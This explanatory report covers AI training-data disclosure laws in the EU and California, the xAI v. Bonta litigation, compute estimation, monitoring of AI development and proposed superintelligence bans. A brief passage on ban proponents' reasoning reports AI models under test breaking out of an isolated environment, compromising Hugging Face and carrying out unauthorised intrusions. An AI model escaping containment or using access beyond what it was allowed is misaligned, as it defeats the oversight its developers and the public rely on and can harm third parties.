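# Training data disclosure, monitoring of AI development, and bans on catastrophically dangerous AI systems

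## Training data, computing power and the three kinds of rule

Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training them on very large amounts of text, images and code, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Governments and campaigners have proposed three kinds of rule for AI development. Disclosure rules require developers to state what data they used to train their models. Monitoring rules let an authority see who is carrying out large-scale development. Bans cover certain systems, above all artificial superintelligence (ASI), which broadly means AI that outperforms people at most mental work. The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, both in force, require disclosure. Bans on superintelligence exist so far only as bills and draft international agreements.

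How well any of these rules can work depends a good deal on how a company builds a model and which parts of that process outsiders can observe.

### How developers make a model, and what traces they leave

Developers begin by assembling data. They copy text from websites, license books and archives, collect code, and add synthetic data, which is material generated by other models. They remove duplicates, spam and other material they don't want the model to learn, then split the rest into tokens, fragments of a few characters each. This stage leaves little evidence outside the company. Website owners can find a crawler's visits in their server logs, and licensing deals produce contracts, but the finished dataset is a set of files that can fit on a handful of hard drives. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, take up about 60 terabytes. Even an auditor who has the files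 may not be able to learn where everything came from. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic material, or which model produced it.

The next stage is pretraining. The model starts as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values. Software feeds it text, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Pretraining has usually taken most of a model's compute, the computing power used to train or run it. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

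Work on this scale is hard to hide. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its Llama 3.1 405B model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of a related type for its V3. Large runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the server hardware around them, then adding about 8% for cooling and the building's other needs. At 700 watts per H100, Meta's chips would draw between 22 and 23 megawatts. A utility would notice a customer of that size, though it could not tell from the meter alone what the customer was computing. Purchase orders and cloud bills provide further evidence.

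A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers put it through post-training. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Post-training once used little compute, but in 2025 Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek's R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, as having used about 20% of its compute in post-training. This shift makes AI development harder to monitor, because much of reinforcement learning is text generation, and chips doing that look much like chips serving customers.

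When a developer releases a model, it either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can then question the model and draw inferences from its answers. Epoch AI, for example, estimates undisclosed training compute from a model's test scores. Outsiders can't do this with a model that stays inside the company. Weights are also easy to move. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

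Staff know about every stage of AI development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work among six ways of checking on developers. How well whistleblowing works, they note, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their scheme is nonetheless based on accounting for chips. They argue that inspectors can count AI compute less intrusively than anything else, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up too little space.

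### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic that a developer performs over a whole training run. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two passes through the model for each token. In the first, which processes the token, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. The second runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, for a total of 6N per token. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts D as the tokens used in the run, so a text that the model goes through three times counts three times.

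Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

One can also estimate the number of operations in a training run from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. An H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 operations a second, and Epoch AI puts the typical share achieved in large runs at 30–50%. At 40%, the example run needs about 182,000 chip-days, or 2,000 chips for three months.

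The formula is quite accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues compare it with. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the active parameters. The formula gives too low a figure when most of the training texts are very long. Estimates from hardware and from parameters generally agree to within a factor of two. A developer can work out both from its plans, so it knows roughly how large a run will be before the run starts.

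A figure for C alone does not show how many parameters and tokens went into a model, because, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, the two trade off directly within a given compute budget. A model with 35 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens requires the same compute as the example above. But an authority that knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third, which ties data rules to compute rules. Suppose a developer declares a 70-billion-parameter model and 5 trillion tokens, but its chips performed 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The declaration accounts for only a third of those operations. The developer might have left out 10 trillion tokens of data or gone through the same 5 trillion three times, and an inspector would have grounds to ask which. Because the calculation can be off by up to a factor of two, it will catch only large omissions.

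Regulators took an interest in compute because of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, data, compute and performance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves on which prediction error falls smoothly as size, data or compute grows. When model size was not a constraint, doubling the data cut the error by about 6%. Developers responded by scaling up, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Legislators have since tied duties to compute thresholds, which are fixed numbers of training operations. Erben and colleagues, who favour such thresholds, concede that compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because better algorithms get more from each operation and developers now spend more compute after pretraining.

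### Disclosure, monitoring and prohibition

Disclosure shows what data a model was trained on. Monitoring shows who is training or running large models, where, and with how much compute. A prohibition specifies which systems nobody may build.

A ban requires monitoring, because a company that sets out to build a forbidden system has no reason to report itself, and release is too late for an authority to find out. The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, accordingly lists monitoring and restriction alongside prevention in its opening statement of purpose.

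Monitoring in turn needs facts from developers. Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking a developer's declared uses of compute and making sure that there are no others. A declaration can be false, or it can be true and still reveal a breach, as when a developer lists a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences. Finding that breach requires examining the data, because counting chips would not reveal it. Undeclared work can take place on a known cluster of chips or on a hidden one. A violator will pick whichever of these routes is checked least well, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

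Of the three kinds of rule, only disclosure can operate alone, but then everyone has to take the developer's word. Records of what ran on the chips are among the few independent ways to test a claim about training data. However, Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained monitoring could leak company secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. They also distinguish whether a developer followed a rule from whether the rule does any good. An inspector could prove that a training run stayed below some number of operations and still not know whether the resulting model is dangerous.

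Verification means establishing whether a party is obeying a rule, and enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach. In nuclear non-proliferation, different bodies do these jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and it refers apparent violations to states for action, mainly through the United Nations Security Council. Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security, calling the party that must show it complied the "prover" and the party that checks the "verifier". The prover may be a company facing a regulator or a government facing another government. Penalties deter little unless someone can detect breaches and someone is willing to punish them. A few proposed technologies, such as tamper-proof chips that cannot run unapproved tasks, would do both jobs.

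Who receives a disclosure also matters. The EU AI Act provides for disclosure to three audiences: the authorities, companies that plan to build a model into their own AI systems, and the public. Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products) to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. According to Erben and colleagues, this documentation must include compute, training time and energy consumption. The article also requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets.

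The public gets a summary of the training content, which Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". This is meant to let copyright holders and others enforce their rights while companies keep their secrets. The people with the strongest reason to check therefore get less information than officials, who can ask for more. But under Recital 108, the AI Office checks only whether a provider has met its duties, and does not go through the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

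### Why people want these rules

The case for disclosure rests mostly on copyright and privacy. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her books, or a patient who fears that his records ended up in a dataset, has little evidence without some account of what the developer used. Supporters of bans worry about catastrophe, particularly from AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, quotes a December 2025 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the worst case is a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". American sponsors of a ban point to events of 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment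 and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic and Meta reported unauthorised intrusions by their own models. These incidents are good evidence that companies can fail to contain their models, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligent system would do.

The demand for a halt first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on training. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They also asked for large pools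 of computing power to be tracked, so the call for a pause came with a call for monitoring from the start.

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Because the statement names a capability and sets no date, unlike the 2023 letter, which named a model and a number of months, it is harder to say when a developer has violated it. More than 134,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but they do not all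 interpret it the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2026 that they would slow down if others did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Such statements are worth something only if each party can check on the others. The act, announced in March, would have halted the building of AI data centres. By September 2026 legislators had moved on to seeking bans on superintelligence itself, through a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States and one written by ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel in the United Kingdom. Neither is likely to pass soon.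 The American bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British one is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

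## What training data laws require developers to disclose

The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU summary follows a standard form, with rules on which sources a company must name. California's law lists 12 topics and lets developers decide how much to write about each.

### The EU template

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. This includes companies that release their models under free and open-source licences. The summary must cover data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone holds rights in the data. It need not cover documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model learns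 from them.

On the form, the provider first gives its name, the model's version and release date, and any existing model that the new one builds on. The provider then ticks a box for the amount of text, which can be less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Images, audio and video have similar ranges. The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, which is too wide for outsiders to test a declaration against a developer's computing power using the formula C ≈ 6ND. The provider also describes the languages and types of content, such as fiction or source code, and gives the date it last collected data.

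The longest part of the form lists data sources, starting with public datasets, which are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (such as text) used in training. It need only describe the rest in general terms. Providers may not split a dataset to get below 3%.

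The rules for private data are looser. If a company has licensed material from publishers or other rights holders, it only has to tick "yes" and state whether the material is text, images, audio or video. The European Commission reasons that these rights holders already know about the use because they signed the contracts. The company must name datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, only if their use is already publicly known. Otherwise, a general description is enough.

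For material that the provider itself scraped from the web, the form requires the names and purposes of its crawlers, the months in which they ran, the kinds of sites they visited, and how they treated paywalls and robots.txt files. Website owners use robots.txt files to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The provider must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000 of them, while a small company that scraped the same number would list 1,000.

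The list gives only domain names, not pages, individual works or the amount taken from each site. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. The list also leaves out web pages that somebody else collected. A developer that trained on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, reports it as a public dataset, with a name and a link, so website owners would have to search the archive to find out whether it includes their pages.

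The provider must state whether it trained on users' conversations with its AI models and, separately, whether it trained on user data from its other products, such as email or social media. If it did either, it must describe the products. For synthetic data, it must name any model on the market that generated the material. If it used an unreleased model, including one of its own, it must give some information about that model and, where necessary, about the model's training data. Without this rule, a company could avoid disclosing a source by training one model on it and then training a second model on the first one's output. A final category covers all other data, such as books the company scanned and examples written by paid workers.

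The last part of the form covers data processing. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and providers must describe how they identify and respect those opt-outs. They also describe, in general terms, how they remove illegal content such as child sexual abuse material.

For models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025, providers must publish the summary by the day of release. For older models, they have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why they could not reasonably recover the information. When a provider trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added. Under the notice, the AI Office was to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to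 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post training data documentation on its website before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians, whether or not they pay. The duty applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. According to the newsletter Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models, and retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity or only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal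 bodies.

The documentation must include a high-level summary that covers:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are acceptable
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
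7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of customers rather than individuals
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise changed the data, and why
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

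An article in the National Law Review notes that "train" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning a system, so the duty covers test data, which the EU form does not mention.

It is unclear how much a developer has to write on each topic. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators first proposed a "description of each dataset" but replaced it with the high-level summary because a company's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. The firm still thinks a single summary of all the datasets arguably defeats the law's purpose, since a list of sources would not show who supplied which dataset. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), found that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's disclosure names a specific dataset, only categories such as publicly available information and data from users.

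AB 2013 sets no penalties, so California's attorney general would probably have to enforce it by suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Developers can look up the EU's maximum fine for a bad summary, but they can't easily tell what counts as a bad summary in California or how much they would have to pay for one.

### One dataset under both laws

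Suppose a large company trains a text model on about 15 trillion tokens. Most come from Common Crawl and from the company's own crawl of 2 million domains. The rest include a pirated collection of 100,000 novels that anyone can download. At 130,000 tokens each, the novels add 13 billion tokens.

| Source | EU summary | AB 2013 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (9 trillion tokens) | Name and link | A source, perhaps only "public internet data" |
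| Pirated novels (13 billion) | General description, without a name | That some of the data is under copyright; perhaps the source |
| Company's own crawl (4 trillion) | Crawler names, dates and 200,000 domains | Collection dates and a general source |
| Licensed newspaper archive (0.5 trillion) | That the company has licensed some text | That the company has licensed data; perhaps the owner |
| Customers' conversations (0.5 trillion) | That the company used them, and from which products | That the data includes personal information |
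| Text from an unreleased model (1 trillion) | Some information about the model | That the company used synthetic data |

A novelist whose book is in the pirated collection would learn little from either document. In the EU, the company must name a public text dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the company's public text, which totals about 9 trillion tokens. That threshold is 270 billion tokens, or some 2 million novels. Because it is a percentage, a company that uses more public data can leave larger datasets unnamed. The novelist could search the EU list of 200,000 domains for her publisher's website, but California requires no such list. California does require developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted work, while the EU form only suggests mentioning it when describing small public datasets. California's requirement is of limited use to her because the answer is "yes" for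 almost every model trained on the web.

A privacy regulator would learn more from the EU summary, which shows which products the company took user data from. The regulator could then ask what those users had agreed to. California's question about personal information is more direct but has the same weakness as its copyright question. If the company crawled a forum where patients discuss their illnesses, the regulator would see this only in the EU summary, and only if the forum ranked among the 200,000 largest domains. Neither document would show how many people's records the company used or whether the model can reproduce them.

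Suppose the crawl also collected thousands of virology papers, and a safety researcher wants to know whether the company filtered them out. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so without data transparency. That is a good argument for some disclosure law, but AB 2013 would not guarantee the researcher an answer, because the company could write that it had removed "harmful content" without mentioning virology. The EU form would not help either, because its question covers illegal content and the papers are legal. The researcher would learn more about synthetic data, since the company must name on the EU form any commercially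 available model that generated it.

None of these readers could find out how much of the training data came from each source or confirm that a particular document was in it.

### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. A day later it posted a short disclosure, which it says reveals no trade secrets. It then requested a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company while the case went on. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments.

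Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court has recognised since 1984 that trade secrets can be property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep hidden. xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. The company argues that forced publication takes the whole property, because an owner's main right in a secret is to keep others out. It adds that the law would fail even under a looser test, which weighs the owner's reasonable expectations and financial loss, because xAI began investing in its data in early 2023 and legislators did not introduce the bill until January 2024.

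The point about expectations is somewhat persuasive for xAI's first models, but less so for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which the company released in 2025, after the governor signed the law in September 2024. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, likewise writes that the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen a takings claim, compared with a law that developers knew about in advance.

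California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. Judge Jesus Bernal largely agreed when he refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's case too abstract. The complaint described how AI companies in general compete over data and conceded that many use overlapping datasets, but it did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

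The free speech argument came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. xAI maintains that consumers judge a model by its performance and have no use for details of its datasets, so the law mainly helps competitors. It also argues that the state favours some viewpoints over others by exempting security, aviation and defence systems and by aiming to expose bias.

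California answers that facts which help people choose between AI products are "classic commercial speech", which gets less protection, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Bernal thought this was probably right. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. According to PPC Land, he found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, and noted that the language about biased datasets came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator. But he had too little evidence to decide whether AB 2013 goes further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough for an injunction, which requires a likelihood of winning.

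xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague to obey. It does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended, so xAI says it cannot tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. The judge observed that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that a law can give fair warning without listing everything it covers. He thought it too early to say more. The 100-page question is a fair one all the same, since the state had not issued guidance on the length or detail of a summary when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026.

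xAI appealed in March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings to wait for the result. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges seemed doubtful about xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had questions for the state as well. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Even when the decision comes, it will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

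The court's reasoning could matter more than the result, because applying strict scrutiny would make other transparency laws much harder to defend, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require AI developers to disclose information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear this outcome even if xAI loses. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for free speech, has taken California's side. Its brief, described on the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, recommends a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

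### How much a summary gives away

The best support for xAI's position is an example about legal data in its motion. Any developer building a model for lawyers would think of copying court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal database, or the Government Publishing Office. A competitor that saw either name in a summary could collect the same material within days. By this argument, a source's name can be valuable even when the source is public and the summary contains none of its text.

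Supporters of the law compare the summary to a food label, which lists ingredients without giving the recipe. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call it "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" that does not require a company to reveal its code, model weights or trade secrets. A competitor that knows a model was trained on court records, novels and source code still does not know how much of each to use or how to filter them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without going to court, and Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts them, xAI would have to show why its own would reveal more.

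The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic shows only that a vague summary does no harm, because their summaries name no datasets. xAI's own summary also shows only this. xAI mainly fears that the state will demand more detail. California declined to rule that out, which is why Bernal found that xAI had the right to sue.

California also has to show that the summaries are useful to consumers, to defend the law against the free speech claim, and that they are of little use to competitors, to defend it against the takings claim. These can both be true for some topics. For example, whether a company trains on its customers' conversations matters to those customers but is of almost no use to a competitor. The conflict arises over sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods, where an answer detailed enough for a novelist to act on would also give competitors some useful information. So the trade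 secret objection is weak against the summaries companies have published, but considerably stronger against the more detailed ones rights holders want.

The EU form handles this conflict better, because the Commission decided in advance how much detail each kind of source requires. Companies don't have to disclose their licensing partners or the proportions of their data. The main exception is the list of domains, which could well give competitors ideas about where to look, although it does not show how heavily a developer relied on any one site. SB 53 instead lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision. Adding one would weaken xAI's takings claim, but it would also let each company make the first decision about what is secret.

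### Confidential disclosure to a regulator

The EU AI Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation that they give only to officials, so competitors learn nothing from it. It must describe where the training data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, how many data points there are, and how the provider cleaned the data and checked for unsuitable sources and bias. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their models are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk, so for many open models the public summary is the only account of the data that the Act requires.

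In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give the department any material it requested for the programme, including code, model weights and the training data itself. They could not deploy a system without taking part, and a violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

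An official with the training data itself, rather than a description of it, could search it for the virology papers or for a particular novel. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could look inside it. A high-level summary would probably not have revealed the problem, so the example supports giving officials access to the data better than it supports AB 2013.

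However, the novelist gains nothing from a search whose results she never sees. S. 2938 covers dangerous capabilities, so the officials running its programme would have no reason to look for her book. Confidential disclosure also requires a government office with the staff to examine what it receives and the security to protect it, since a collection of several companies' training data and model weights would be an obvious target for spies. And an official who receives 15 trillion tokens from a developer must still verify that the model was trained on those tokens and no others.

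## Whether developers comply with disclosure duties

By early 2026 a few small developers had published the training data summary that the EU AI Act requires, and most had done it well. Researchers looked for summaries from the largest companies and found none. In August 2026 the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information. In California, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted documents under AB 2013, but these were short or very general.

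### Grades for the first EU summaries

The most detailed check so far comes from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla, which funded the work. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), breaks the Commission's form into 242 items, such as the provider's name or its contact details. An assessor scores each item 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the score by a weight so that key facts about data sources count for more than routine details.

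Each item tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count toward a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count toward a usefulness score. The researchers average the results across the sections of the form and convert them to letter grades. They don't score questions that don't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data isn't marked down for leaving the follow-up fields blank.

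In January 2026, the researchers searched the web, model repositories, company legal pages and technical reports for AI Act training data summaries. They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then widened the search to open-source developers and found four documents labelled as summaries. They also graded a data card that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model because it resembled the AI Act form, although Microsoft did not present it as a summary under the Act.

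| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The four labelled summaries mostly lost marks for things their developers could easily fix. Bria gave contact details for its authorised representative but not for the company itself. Hugging Face used the field for unreleased models to list models already on the market that had generated its synthetic data. SpeakLeash referred readers to research papers for details of its public datasets. Every developer was weak on the general information section, with transparency scores between 70% and 87%.

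Microsoft's card left out the section on users' data and scored under 4% for transparency on public data sources, compared with 96% for Hugging Face's. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Five documents are a small sample, and one person scored them while a second checked the results. The grades also depend on how much a developer has to explain. Bria reports that it trained only on licensed material. The form asks very little about such material, so Bria got full marks for transparency on every section about data.

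*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article about these results, argues that well-funded laboratories can surely fill in a form that small teams have completed. This is convincing about the paperwork, but a large company that has crawled millions of sites, used its customers' data and faces copyright suits has much more to lose from disclosure than a small team does. The researchers themselves think developers became secretive partly to avoid liability.

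Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. Summaries for their older models were not yet due. Even so, an AI Office official complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

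### Companies that signed the EU code

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they intend to comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A German study gives some idea of whether signatories disclose more. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared 39 language models for Bundesdruckerei, a company that works with German public bodies. They used each model's website, model card and technical papers to answer 21 questions about its documentation, and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Two people scored independently. The team then checked the scores with an AI model and reviewed the 27.4% of cases where its results differed from the human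 scores.

The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, against 26.3 for the other 21. However, signatories get two of their points just for having signed the code. Without those points, their models average 25.6, slightly less than the rest. On training data, the signatories' models earned 45.1% of the available points, against 51.2% for the others.

The comparison undermines the use of a signature as evidence that a company is open about its data, but it doesn't show that signing makes companies more secretive. The 18 models come from only four companies, and some, such as GPT-4o, are older than the code. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that the other group scored better on data because it includes more open-weight models, which tend to come with more technical documentation.

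Documentation of training data was poor in both groups. Only 7 of the 39 models came with a full account of how the developer selected and prepared the data, and about half had no information on measures against unsuitable material. Dalerci and colleagues note that, similarly, training data and computing power were the two most opaque areas in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI companies on what they disclose.

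### The first EU requests

The European Commission relied on informal talks with providers until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office still describes such talks as "a first tool of choice" in the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and the formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". A legal commentary on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which cannot be right because the press had reported them by 26 August.

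The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft and monitor their use. The other questions concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said these went to developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some recipients may therefore have published the form, so the number of requests does not show how many forms are missing. The Commission has not released the list of companies.

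In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, but these were about safety incidents, such as how many had occurred and whether they had affected the EU. Campaign groups and researchers then wrote to EU leaders asking them to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). No fine over a training data summary had become public by then.

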